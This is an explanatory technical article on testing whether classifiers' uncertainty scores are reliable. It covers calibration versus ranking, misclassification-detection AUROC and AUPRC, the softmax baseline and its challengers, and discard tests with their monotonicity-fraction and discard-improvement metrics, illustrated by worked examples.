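# Testing whether a model's uncertainty estimates are reliable: discard tests, misclassification-detection AUROC and uncertainty density plots

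## What it means for an uncertainty score to be reliable

Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning concerned with how far to trust a model's individual predictions. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, may label a scan "healthy" and attach a number to that label. The number is an uncertainty score if higher values mean less certainty about the label, and a confidence score if they mean more.

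People want uncertainty scores mostly to decide which cases a model can handle alone and which a human should check. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, mention a post office where a neural network sorts letters by zip code and a human takes the uncertain ones. In medical imaging, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, worry about silent errors, which nobody reviews because nothing marks them as doubtful. In both settings, the score helps only if the network is wrong more often on the cases it marks as uncertain than on the rest. Otherwise, people spend their time rechecking correct readings while errors go unreviewed.

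### Why a single prediction cannot settle it

Once the true answer is known, we can compare a prediction with it and give the prediction a correctness label, but there is no such label for how uncertain the model should have been. Suppose a network gives its reading of an X-ray a 90% chance of being wrong, and the reading turns out to be right. The estimate may still have been sound, because it left a 10% chance of the reading being right. Likewise, a 10% estimated chance of error may have been sound even if the reading turns out to be wrong.

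Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, noted that "ground truth" uncertainty is usually unavailable. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the "judge problem", because when a language model reports 80% confidence, it is unclear who decides whether 80% was the right figure. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, define a perfect classifier as one that outputs exactly the frequencies that would emerge over an endless run of data, which by definition nobody can confirm from a finite test set.

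One option is to have several people label the same item and treat their disagreement as the true uncertainty. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) presents this as fairly promising for language datasets with several annotations per item. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) raises the questions of how many people are needed and how to choose them. Lambert and colleagues doubt that disagreement reflects true uncertainty, at least for scans, since experts outline the same tumour differently partly because of experience and habit, which have little to do with how ambiguous the image is.

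Uncertainty estimates have to be checked over many predictions together. If a hundred predictions each have a stated 10% chance of error and forty of them are wrong, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that truthful uncertainties must pass such a check, but untruthful ones can pass it too, because a group average can be right while the individual estimates are badly off.

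### Where the scores come from

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the highest class probability. A classifying network usually ends in a step called softmax, which turns its raw outputs into one probability per class, so the score takes almost no extra computation. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.3.

Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. For probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

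H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. The two scores can disagree about which of two predictions is the shakier. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 come to about 1.16 bits, so entropy puts the second prediction higher. One minus the highest probability puts it lower, at 0.3 against 0.5.

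Both scores rely on the network's probabilities being trustworthy. Gal and Ghahramani warn that people often misread softmax output as the model's confidence, and they illustrate how a network can assign an input to a class with probability 1 even when the input is far from all the training data. Several methods therefore make multiple predictions for each input and use their variance, the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean, as the score.

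- An ensemble is a set of separate networks for the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five by default, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order, and average their probabilities.
- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani leave it switched on at prediction time and run the same input through many times, so that each pass gives a slightly different answer.
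- In a Bayesian neural network each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) is a probability distribution with a mean and a spread. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, draw fresh weights from these distributions for each run. The result behaves like an unlimited ensemble, for about twice as many parameters as an ordinary network.

Convenience seems to explain much of the choice of uncertainty method. Lambert and colleagues counted 199 uncertainty methods across 130 medical-imaging papers, and about 42% were Monte Carlo dropout, which works with any network that already uses dropout. Bayesian networks, which have stronger theory behind them, were rare. The *Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* describes a weakness that all of these variance scores share. If every member of an ensemble puts high probability on the same wrong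 class, the variance is low and the mistake looks like a safe prediction.

Different scores can also pick out very different cases. For each of three language-model uncertainty scores, Chen and colleagues listed the 10% of questions in one dataset with the highest uncertainty. One score was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how widely their meanings spread. Another was the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Of the questions on at least one of these two lists, only 8% were on both. The highest overlap between any two of the three lists was 22%. Choosing between such lists requires checking which answers were wrong.

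### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Much of the literature sorts uncertainty by its cause. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and more information about the coin won't remove it. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from ignorance, and looking the word up in a dictionary would remove it.

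An ensemble can estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. If four networks answer a yes-or-no question and all give "yes" a probability of 50%, the average is 50% and the variance is zero. If two give 90% and two give 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16. A common formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction, counts the average entropy of the individual networks as aleatoric, and counts the rest, which comes from their disagreement, as epistemic. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. When the networks agree, the whole bit is aleatoric, but when they split, about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

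The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that has ruled out every model except two, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is the maximum possible if defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if defined by how many models remain plausible. They also cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two were nearly the same quantity. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the whole scheme. Even whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on what one holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap heavily on one measurement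 may separate cleanly once a second is available.

Catching mistakes mostly doesn't require knowing why the model is uncertain. A misread seven is an error whether the handwriting was illegible or the network had seen too few sevens in training. The cause matters more for deciding what to do next, because extra training data might help if sevens were scarce but probably won't help if the handwriting was illegible.

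### Ranking and calibration

Reliability can mean either ranking quality, which is whether the score is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, or calibration, which is whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the usual example of calibration: on the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time.

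A model can have either without the other. Suppose two models make the same four predictions, one of which is wrong, and each model assigns a chance of error to every prediction.

| Prediction | Label | Model A: stated chance of error | Model B: stated chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 99% | 25% |
| 2 | right | 98% | 25% |
| 3 | right | 97% | 25% |
| 4 | right | 96% | 25% |

Model A ranks the predictions perfectly, since it gives the one mistake the highest probability of error. But its probabilities are far too high, adding up to 3.9 expected errors in four predictions when there was only one. Model B gives every prediction the average error rate, one in four. It is calibrated overall, since a quarter of its predictions are wrong, but it is useless for choosing which prediction to recheck if there is only time for one. Model B lacks what statisticians call discrimination.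 *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) defines a predictor that always outputs the overall mean as one that does not discriminate.

Real models can behave much like Model B. The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy can bring this error to zero by reporting that one figure for every input. Something similar happened unintentionally when researchers asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to state its confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Its stated confidence was well calibrated, but according to *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*,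 this was because the questions were easy and the model kept giving the same high figures.

A flat score doesn't always reflect a flaw in the model. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes a calibrated predictor that gives a coin a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, in which case 50% is the best possible answer. Or there may be two kinds of coin with opposite biases that the predictor can't tell apart, and a predictor that could would do much better. Similarly, poor ranking can mean that the cases are about equally hard, or that the score misses real differences in difficulty.

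Repairing calibration does little to improve ranking. The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before the softmax step. In figures that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, it cut one image classifier's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. But with two classes it cannot change the order of the predictions, because it adjusts every confidence by the same increasing function. With more classes it can change the order somewhat. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), a study of classifiers that may decline to answer, reports modest gains in ranking from temperature scaling, too small to close the gap to an ideal ordering.

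Which property matters depends on the use. Someone weighing an operation against the chance that a diagnosis is wrong needs that probability to be accurate. Sending the most uncertain tenth of cases to an expert requires only a correct ranking, and Mucsányi and colleagues regard the ranking condition as sufficient for many applications of that sort. Either property may fail under a distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on three artificial datasets and found them all reasonably well calibrated. But none of the four deep-learning methods among them became consistently more uncertain on inputs far from the training data, where a warning would be most useful.

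### Ten predictions to test

A small invented example shows how the tests for ranking quality work. It lists ten predictions in order of uncertainty, each labelled correct or incorrect.

| Prediction | Uncertainty score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.80 | right |
| 3 | 0.70 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.60 | right |
| 5 | 0.50 | right |
| 6 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 7 | 0.30 | right |
| 8 | 0.20 | right |
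| 9 | 0.15 | right |
| 10 | 0.10 | right |

Three of the ten predictions are wrong. An ideal score would rank them as the three most uncertain, but this one ranks them first, third and sixth. It is clearly better than chance but imperfect, and the tests measure how good it is.

A discard test removes predictions in order, starting with the most uncertain, and measures the error among those that remain. Misclassification detection measures how well the score identifies wrong predictions, usually by AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is a related measure that depends on how common mistakes are. An uncertainty density plot draws one smoothed curve for the scores of the wrong predictions and another for the right ones, to show how much the two overlap.

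Halving all ten scores would not change the discard order or the AUROC, and would only compress the density plot along its score axis. So none of these tests detects another flaw in the scores. Read as probabilities of error, they add up to 4.65 expected mistakes, but there were three.

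## Detecting a classifier's mistakes: the softmax baseline of 2016

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, examined how well the highest softmax probability detects a classifier's mistakes. Even a probability that is far too high can be useful for this if it tends to be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. Still, there was reason to expect it to work poorly. Softmax uses the exponential function, which grows so fast that a small change in a network's raw outputs can change the probabilities a lot. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, it classified the noise as a digit with an average probability of 91%.

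They tested this by treating error detection as a second classification problem, in which a detector has to tell wrong predictions from right ones using only the highest softmax probability.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. If a classifier is wrong 2% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time but catches no mistakes. Accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging a prediction, since a lower threshold on the uncertainty score catches more mistakes but causes more false alarms. AUROC and AUPRC summarize performance across all thresholds, and a score that is the same for every prediction only reaches chance level on either.

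### Building the ROC curve

In the ten-prediction example, predictions 1, 3 and 6 are wrong. Suppose a reviewer flags the predictions one at a time, from most to least uncertain. After each flag, recall is the share of the wrong predictions flagged so far, the false positive rate is the share of the right predictions flagged so far, and precision is the share of the flagged predictions that are wrong.

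| Predictions flagged | Latest one | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 2 | right | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/2 |
| 3 | wrong | 2/3 | 1/7 | 2/3 |
| 4 | right | 2/3 | 2/7 | 2/4 |
| 5 | right | 2/3 | 3/7 | 2/5 |
| 6 | wrong | 3/3 | 3/7 | 3/6 |
| 7 | right | 3/3 | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| 8 | right | 3/3 | 5/7 | 3/8 |
| 9 | right | 3/3 | 6/7 | 3/9 |
| 10 | right | 3/3 | 7/7 | 3/10 |

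The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve has recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left corner, rises by 1/3 at each wrong prediction and moves right by 1/7 at each correct one. The area under it consists of seven columns, one for each correct prediction, all 1/7 wide. Their heights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 17/3, so the area is 17/21, or 0.81.

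Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one. Prediction 1 scores higher than all seven right predictions, prediction 3 scores higher than six, and prediction 6 scores higher than four, so 17 pairs are in the correct order. The two methods agree because each column's height is the share of wrong predictions that rank above that column's right prediction.

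A random score has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel grade 0.8 to 0.9 as "Good" and 0.9 to 1 as "Excellent", though they call this scale debatable and imprecise.

The AUROC depends only on which of two scores is larger, so halving the scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function to them, leaves it at 0.81. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulate two models that make identical predictions. The first is calibrated, with confidences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second has the same confidences squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1, which makes it very overconfident. The expected calibration error is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, but the AUROC is 0.82 for both.

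Something close to this happens with real networks. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied temperature scaling to 16 pairs of image classifier and dataset, and the average AUROC was 0.876 both before and after.

### Precision, recall and the choice of positive class

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. A common way to compute the area under it is average precision, the mean of the precisions at the steps where a new wrong prediction turns up. In the example these are the first, third and sixth steps, with precisions of 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.72.

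That figure treats errors as the positive class, the one the detector is looking for. The detector could instead look for correct predictions, starting from the least uncertain. The first four predictions are correct and the fifth is wrong, and the precisions at the seven correct predictions are 1, 1, 1, 1, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/9, which average 0.92. The ranking is the same as before, and so is the AUROC, because both versions count the pairs in which the wrong prediction is more uncertain than the correct one.

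The two average precisions differ so much mainly because their chance levels differ. If the examples are ranked at random, the precision at any depth should be about the share of positives in the whole set, which is 0.30 for errors and 0.70 for correct predictions. The score of 0.72 for errors is therefore a larger improvement on chance than the score of 0.92 for correct predictions. To interpret an AUPRC, readers need to know which class was positive and how common it was.

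For very small sets, the share of positives only roughly approximates the average precision expected from a random ordering. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that the difference is large when there are few items. Over all possible orders of the ten predictions, the mean average precision is 0.45 with errors as positives and 0.76 with correct predictions as positives, compared with shares of 0.3 and 0.7. The mean is higher than the share because an error ranked first by luck has a precision of 1, which contributes 1/3 to the average precision when there are only three errors. With 10,000 predictions, the difference is below 0.001.

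### What the baseline achieved on images and text

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error detection on nine tasks. Three use image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour pictures in 10 and 100 classes). Four involve classifying text. In IMDB, the network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in the other three it identifies a text's subject, from 15 options for Newsgroups and from 6 or 40 for Reuters. In the last two tasks, the network labels the part of speech of each word in *Wall Street Journal* articles or in tweets. All the figures below are percentages, and the AUPRC columns give the chance level in brackets.

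| Task | Classifier's error rate | AUROC | AUPRC, errors positive | AUPRC, correct positive | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 100 (98) | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 93 | 43 (5) | 100 (95) | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 96 (79) | 66 |
| IMDB | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 97 (88) | 74 |
| 15 Newsgroups | 7.31 | 89 | 42 (7.3) | 99 (93) | 53 |
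| Reuters 6 | 2.53 | 89 | 35 (2.5) | 100 (98) | 77 |
| Reuters 40 | 7.55 | 91 | 45 (7.6) | 99 (92) | 62 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.68 | 96 | 51 (3.7) | 100 (96) | 71 |
| Twitter | 12.59 | 89 | 53 (13) | 98 (87) | 69 |

The AUROC was far above 50 on every task. The last column shows why softmax probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. The MNIST network's average confidence on the digits it misread was 86%. Confidence was still excellent for ranking correct predictions above errors, because it tended to be even higher on the digits the network read correctly.

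The column for correct predictions is nearly useless for comparing tasks. On MNIST, a random score would already get 98, which is almost perfect. With errors as the positive class, chance is 1.7 and the baseline reaches 48.

On Reuters 6, the AUROC is 89, but the AUPRC for errors is only 35. Mistakes are rare there, at about 25 in every 1,000 predictions. If a threshold caught 20 of those 25 and flagged just 10% of the 975 correct predictions (about 97), a reviewer would have to go through 117 stories to find 20 mistakes. False alarms would outnumber detected mistakes almost five to one because there are so many more correct predictions than mistakes.

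Two other tasks have an AUROC of 89, and their AUPRC for errors rises with the error rate, from 42 for 15 Newsgroups (7.3% of predictions wrong) to 53 for Twitter (12.6% wrong). Relative to chance, the order is reversed, with AUPRC at 14 times the chance level for Reuters 6 and about four times for Twitter. Twitter's higher AUPRC therefore doesn't mean that its score ranks errors better.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both measures because they considered AUROC "not ideal" when one class is much more common than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) had argued in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that people draw wrong conclusions from ROC plots of imbalanced data because they misinterpret specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The Reuters example is such a case, because a false positive rate of 10% looks harmless even though it means that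 many stories are false positives.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject, on theoretical grounds, the common belief that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models when positives are rare. They also show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common, at the expense of other groups. For misclassification detection, it seems best to report both. AUPRC for errors is closer to what a reviewer will experience at a particular error rate, while AUROC measures the quality of the ranking regardless of how common errors are.

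Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether low softmax probabilities in speech recognition reveal recordings unlike the training data, such as speech with airport noise or speech in Chinese, and got an AUROC of 97 overall. They did not test error detection on this task because a transcript can be slightly or badly wrong, so its errors "are not binary" and cannot be simply labelled correct or incorrect.

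That task is out-of-distribution detection, and success at it doesn't guarantee success at catching mistakes, since a network may handle an unusual input correctly or fail on an ordinary one. To improve on softmax, Hendrycks and Gimpel added a component that reconstructs the input and uses the result to estimate whether the input is abnormal. On one set of speech tests it raised the average AUROC from 80 to 97, but they reported results for it only on out-of-distribution inputs, so the gain may not extend to catching mistakes.

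### Attempts to beat it

Bernhardt and colleagues directly tested whether newer scores catch more mistakes than softmax. They compared nine confidence scores, including softmax, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, TrustScore and ConfidNet, on six medical datasets that included chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, retinal photographs and microscope images. TrustScore uses the network's internal representation of the images to compare an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. ConfidNet is a second network trained to predict the probability that the first one gives to the true class.

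None of the alternatives consistently beat softmax, and this held when the researchers repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. Ensembles made more accurate predictions but were not consistently better for detecting misclassifications. TrustScore did well on some datasets but clearly worse than softmax on two. Softmax had an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, but a threshold that accepted 80% of the correct predictions also accepted a large share of the errors on most datasets.

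Earlier papers may have been more optimistic partly because of how they ran the comparison. Bernhardt and colleagues note that some had tested Monte Carlo dropout against the softmax score of a network trained without dropout, so any difference could have come from the training and not from the score. Bernhardt and colleagues trained all their own networks with dropout and switched it on at prediction time only for the Monte Carlo version.

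A new score can also turn out to be the old one in another form. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, worked with a network that sorts gene-therapy viruses into three types according to the DNA they carry. After recalibrating the network's probabilities, they measured how far each prediction lies from complete certainty, using a distance from information geometry. If p is the highest calibrated probability, their reliability score is

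R = exp(−2λ arccos √p),

where λ is a constant they set to 1. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.801, and for plain maximum probability and entropy it was about 0.80.

For maximum probability, the match follows from the formula. R rises whenever p rises, so if the probabilities are the same, both rank the predictions in the same order and must have the same AUROC. Das and colleagues sent the 34.5% of cases with R below 0.4451 to a human, and the error rate on the rest was 6.9%, down from 16.8% overall. But R is below 0.4451 exactly when p is below about 0.845, so a plain threshold on the calibrated probability would have selected the same cases. They justify their score by its theoretical guarantees and don't claim better detection, but a reader who saw only the 0.801 could easily mistake it for an improvement.

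Other methods use information that the softmax output lacks. Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction is more likely to be wrong if it changes when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or brightened. Their consistency score combines how often the predicted label stays the same under six such changes with how much the confidence shifts. Across the 16 combinations of classifier and dataset, its AUROC was 0.819, against 0.876 for softmax, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

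The consistency score adds little to what the original output already shows, which is the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs. A label can flip only if this gap is small compared with how much changing the image moves the outputs. The score can therefore add information only if wrong predictions move more than right ones with the same gap, and they hardly do. Among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

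Distance to the training data is another candidate score for detecting mistakes. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 0.9230 for softmax, 0.9233 for entropy and 0.8224 for the distance between an image and the centre of its predicted class. Combining all three gave only 0.8814. The way Gogulapati fitted the combination may explain this result: the fitting used 1,000 images, only 76 of which were errors, and aimed for accurate error probabilities rather than a good ranking. The study covers a single training run, so the difference between softmax and entropy is too small to be meaningful, but both scored well above distance and the combination.

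### Where other scores do better

Kalita and Singh improved on the softmax baseline by averaging the network's probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image. On 14 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. On 13 other networks, which had been pretrained on a much larger image collection and given only a new final layer for CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.865 with or without averaging.

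Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, present the broadest evidence that a feature distance can help detect mistakes. They argue that earlier attempts failed because ordinary distances mostly measure how well an image fits one class and not the others, which the softmax probability already reflects. Their method, CANARY, first removes the main directions of variation from the network's internal representation of the image. It then measures how unusual the remainder is compared with those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the softmax score, giving most of the weight to softmax.

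They tested five networks on 77 altered or unusual versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for 385 test sets in all. CANARY's AUROC was at least as high as softmax's on 379 of them and at most 0.0002 lower on the other six. The gains were small on the three networks they report in detail. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 with softmax to 0.8545 with CANARY on the network where softmax did best, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on the one where it did worst. Of the 18 other existing methods in the comparison, only one had a higher average AUROC than softmax on any of the three networks, and its lead was 0.0002.

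Which method looks better can also depend on the measure. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, developed a score that learns which pairs of classes a network tends to confuse. If the network often mistakes cats for dogs, a prediction split between cat and dog gets a higher uncertainty score than the same split between cat and ship. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the correct predictions and measured the share of errors that were also accepted. On one CIFAR-10 network, this was 32.7% with softmax and 18.3% with the new score. Yet they report similar AUROC for all the methods. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can hide a real gain at one of them.

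*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) instead changes the task, requiring a system to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax was a robust baseline on this task too, but using two separate scores worked better than using any single one.

These results are a strong reason to include softmax in every evaluation. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a new score reached an AUROC of 0.80 because it is good or because the network's errors were easy to spot. Most competing scores need extra training, stored data or repeated runs. Softmax needs none of these, so the others are worth using only if they perform better.

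The comparison has to use the same network, because different classifiers make different mistakes, which complicates comparing their AUROCs. Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to choose their own datasets and compute the softmax score from their own classifiers, rather than compare their results with the numbers published in 2016. They also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy next to the detection results, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPRC for detecting errors.

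## Weather forecasting and the discard test

Many weather forecasts predict a quantity, so their errors vary in size. If a network predicts 12 °C and the thermometer shows 13 °C, the forecast is off by one degree, and calling it correct or incorrect requires a cut-off. AUROC and AUPRC need that cut-off because they compare wrong predictions with right ones. The discard test works with any error that researchers can average over a group of predictions, so it needs no cut-off.

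Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and Evaluating Uncertainty Estimates with Neural Networks for Environmental-Science Applications*, describe the test in a guide for environmental scientists. It has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions from most to least uncertain.
2. Remove a fixed share of them, starting with the most uncertain.
3. Recompute the error on the predictions that remain.
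4. Repeat with a larger share, until only the most confident predictions are left.

Plotting the error against the share removed gives the discard curve. If the uncertainty score is useful, the error should fall at every step, because the predictions removed should have larger errors than those that remain. A forecaster could then use the network's predictions when their uncertainty is low and another method when it is high.

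### Earlier versions of the curve

Researchers drew the same kind of curve for classifiers long before this, usually with accuracy on the vertical axis, so it rises instead of falling. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) trace the idea to Chow, who suggested in 1957 that a classifier should decline to classify an input if no class is probable enough. In 1970 Chow argued that the error rate falls steadily as the share of rejected inputs grows. But Chow's optimal trade-off between errors and rejections requires the exact probability of each class, and real classifiers only estimate these probabilities.

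Nadeem and colleagues compared classifiers that diagnose cancer from gene activity, a task where they considered giving no answer safer than giving a doubtful one. They plotted accuracy on the remaining samples at 500 rejection levels, from rejecting nothing to rejecting everything. In one simulation with two common types of classifier, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest 85% when both had to classify every sample, but the random forest was more accurate when each could reject half the samples. The classifier with the highest overall accuracy may therefore not be the most accurate once it can reject hard cases.

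Haynes and colleagues took their inspiration from climate research. In *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, Barnes and Barnes (2021) looked for "forecasts of opportunity", situations where the climate is more predictable than usual, such as a strong El Niño. For each forecast, their network gives a best guess and a standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty. They kept the forecasts with the smallest standard deviations and plotted the average error against the share kept.

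Barnes and Barnes tested this on artificial data, which let them decide in advance which forecasts should be uncertain. Each input was a map of sea surface temperatures, and the network predicted a number that depended on the whole map. For the 71% of maps without a strong El Niño, they shuffled these numbers, so the maps contained no information about them. The error fell as the network kept fewer forecasts, so its standard deviations helped separate the predictable cases from the unpredictable ones. A second network, which learned during training to focus on the cases it was confident about, had an even lower error, especially when it kept less than 30% of the forecasts.

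### Monotonicity fraction and discard improvement

Haynes and colleagues summarize the curve with two numbers. The monotonicity fraction (MF) is the share of steps at which the error does not rise, and the discard improvement (DI) is the average fall in error per step. If N is the number of discard fractions, starting with zero, and εᵢ is the error at the i-th of them, then

MF = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ I(εᵢ ≥ εᵢ₊₁)

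DI = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ (εᵢ − εᵢ₊₁)

Both sums run over the N − 1 steps from one fraction to the next. I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best possible MF is 1. A higher DI is better, but DI has no fixed maximum and is in the same units as the error, so a DI in degrees can't be compared with one in percentage points.

The ten predictions from the earlier example, removed one at a time until one remains, give these error rates:

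| Predictions removed | Latest one removed | Wrong among the rest | Error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 of 10 | 0.300 | |
| 1 | wrong | 2 of 9 | 0.222 | falls |
| 2 | right | 2 of 8 | 0.250 | rises |
| 3 | wrong | 1 of 7 | 0.143 | falls |
| 4 | right | 1 of 6 | 0.167 | rises |
| 5 | right | 1 of 5 | 0.200 | rises |
| 6 | wrong | 0 of 4 | 0 | falls |
| 7 | right | 0 of 3 | 0 | flat |
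| 8 | right | 0 of 2 | 0 | flat |
| 9 | right | 0 of 1 | 0 | flat |

The error falls at three of the nine steps and stays the same at three more, so MF is 6/9, or 0.67. DI is 0.3/9, or 0.033, an average fall of 3.3 percentage points per step.

Discarding a correct prediction while mistakes remain raises the error rate. If a larger batch has an average error of b and the predictions left after discarding it have an average error of r, the overall error is a weighted average of b and r before the discard and r afterwards, so it rises only if r is larger than b. MF is therefore the share of batches whose average error is at least as high as that of all the less uncertain predictions combined.

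This is a weaker condition than a correct ordering. Four equal batches with average errors of 4, 6, 1 and 1 have an MF of 1, even though the second batch should have been discarded before the first because its average error is larger.

### Two weaknesses

The formula for DI simplifies a great deal. Every error except the first and the last appears in the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel:

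(ε₁ − ε₂) + (ε₂ − ε₃) + … + (ε_{N−1} − ε_N) = ε₁ − ε_N

DI is therefore just the first error minus the last, divided by the number of steps. The shape of the curve in between makes no difference. Reordering the ten predictions shows how misleading this can be:

| Order, from most to least uncertain | AUROC | MF | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, then 7 right (ideal) | 1 | 1 | 0.033 |
| The original example | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.033 |
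| 6 right, then 3 wrong, then 1 right | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.033 |

In the last of these orders, removing the first six predictions raises the error rate from 0.3 to 0.75, which is about as bad as a discard curve can get. DI is still as high as for the ideal order, because all three orders end with a correct prediction and thus zero error. If the least uncertain prediction were wrong, DI would be (0.3 − 1)/9, or −0.078, however good the rest of the order was. A large test set makes DI less sensitive to any single prediction, since a researcher who stops after removing 90% of 10,000 predictions still has 1,000 left. But DI still depends only on the overall error and the error of the most confident tenth.

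MF has a different problem because it counts flat steps as successes. In the example, three of the six successes come after the last mistake is discarded, when the error rate can only stay at zero. For a classifier that makes no mistakes, every step is flat, so MF is 1 even if the uncertainty score is random. Counting only strict falls wouldn't help, because the ideal order removes the three mistakes first and the error rate can't fall after that. It would score 3/9, the same as the original example.

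MF and DI also depend on the step size. Discarding the ten predictions two at a time until two are left gives error rates of 0.300, 0.250, 0.167, 0 and 0. MF rises from 0.67 to 1 and DI from 0.033 to 0.075, although the predictions and their scores have not changed.

Researchers choose very different step sizes. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) uses 10 discard fractions, and *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) uses 200. For a curve with the same start and end, DI would be about 22 times as large with 10 fractions as with 200.

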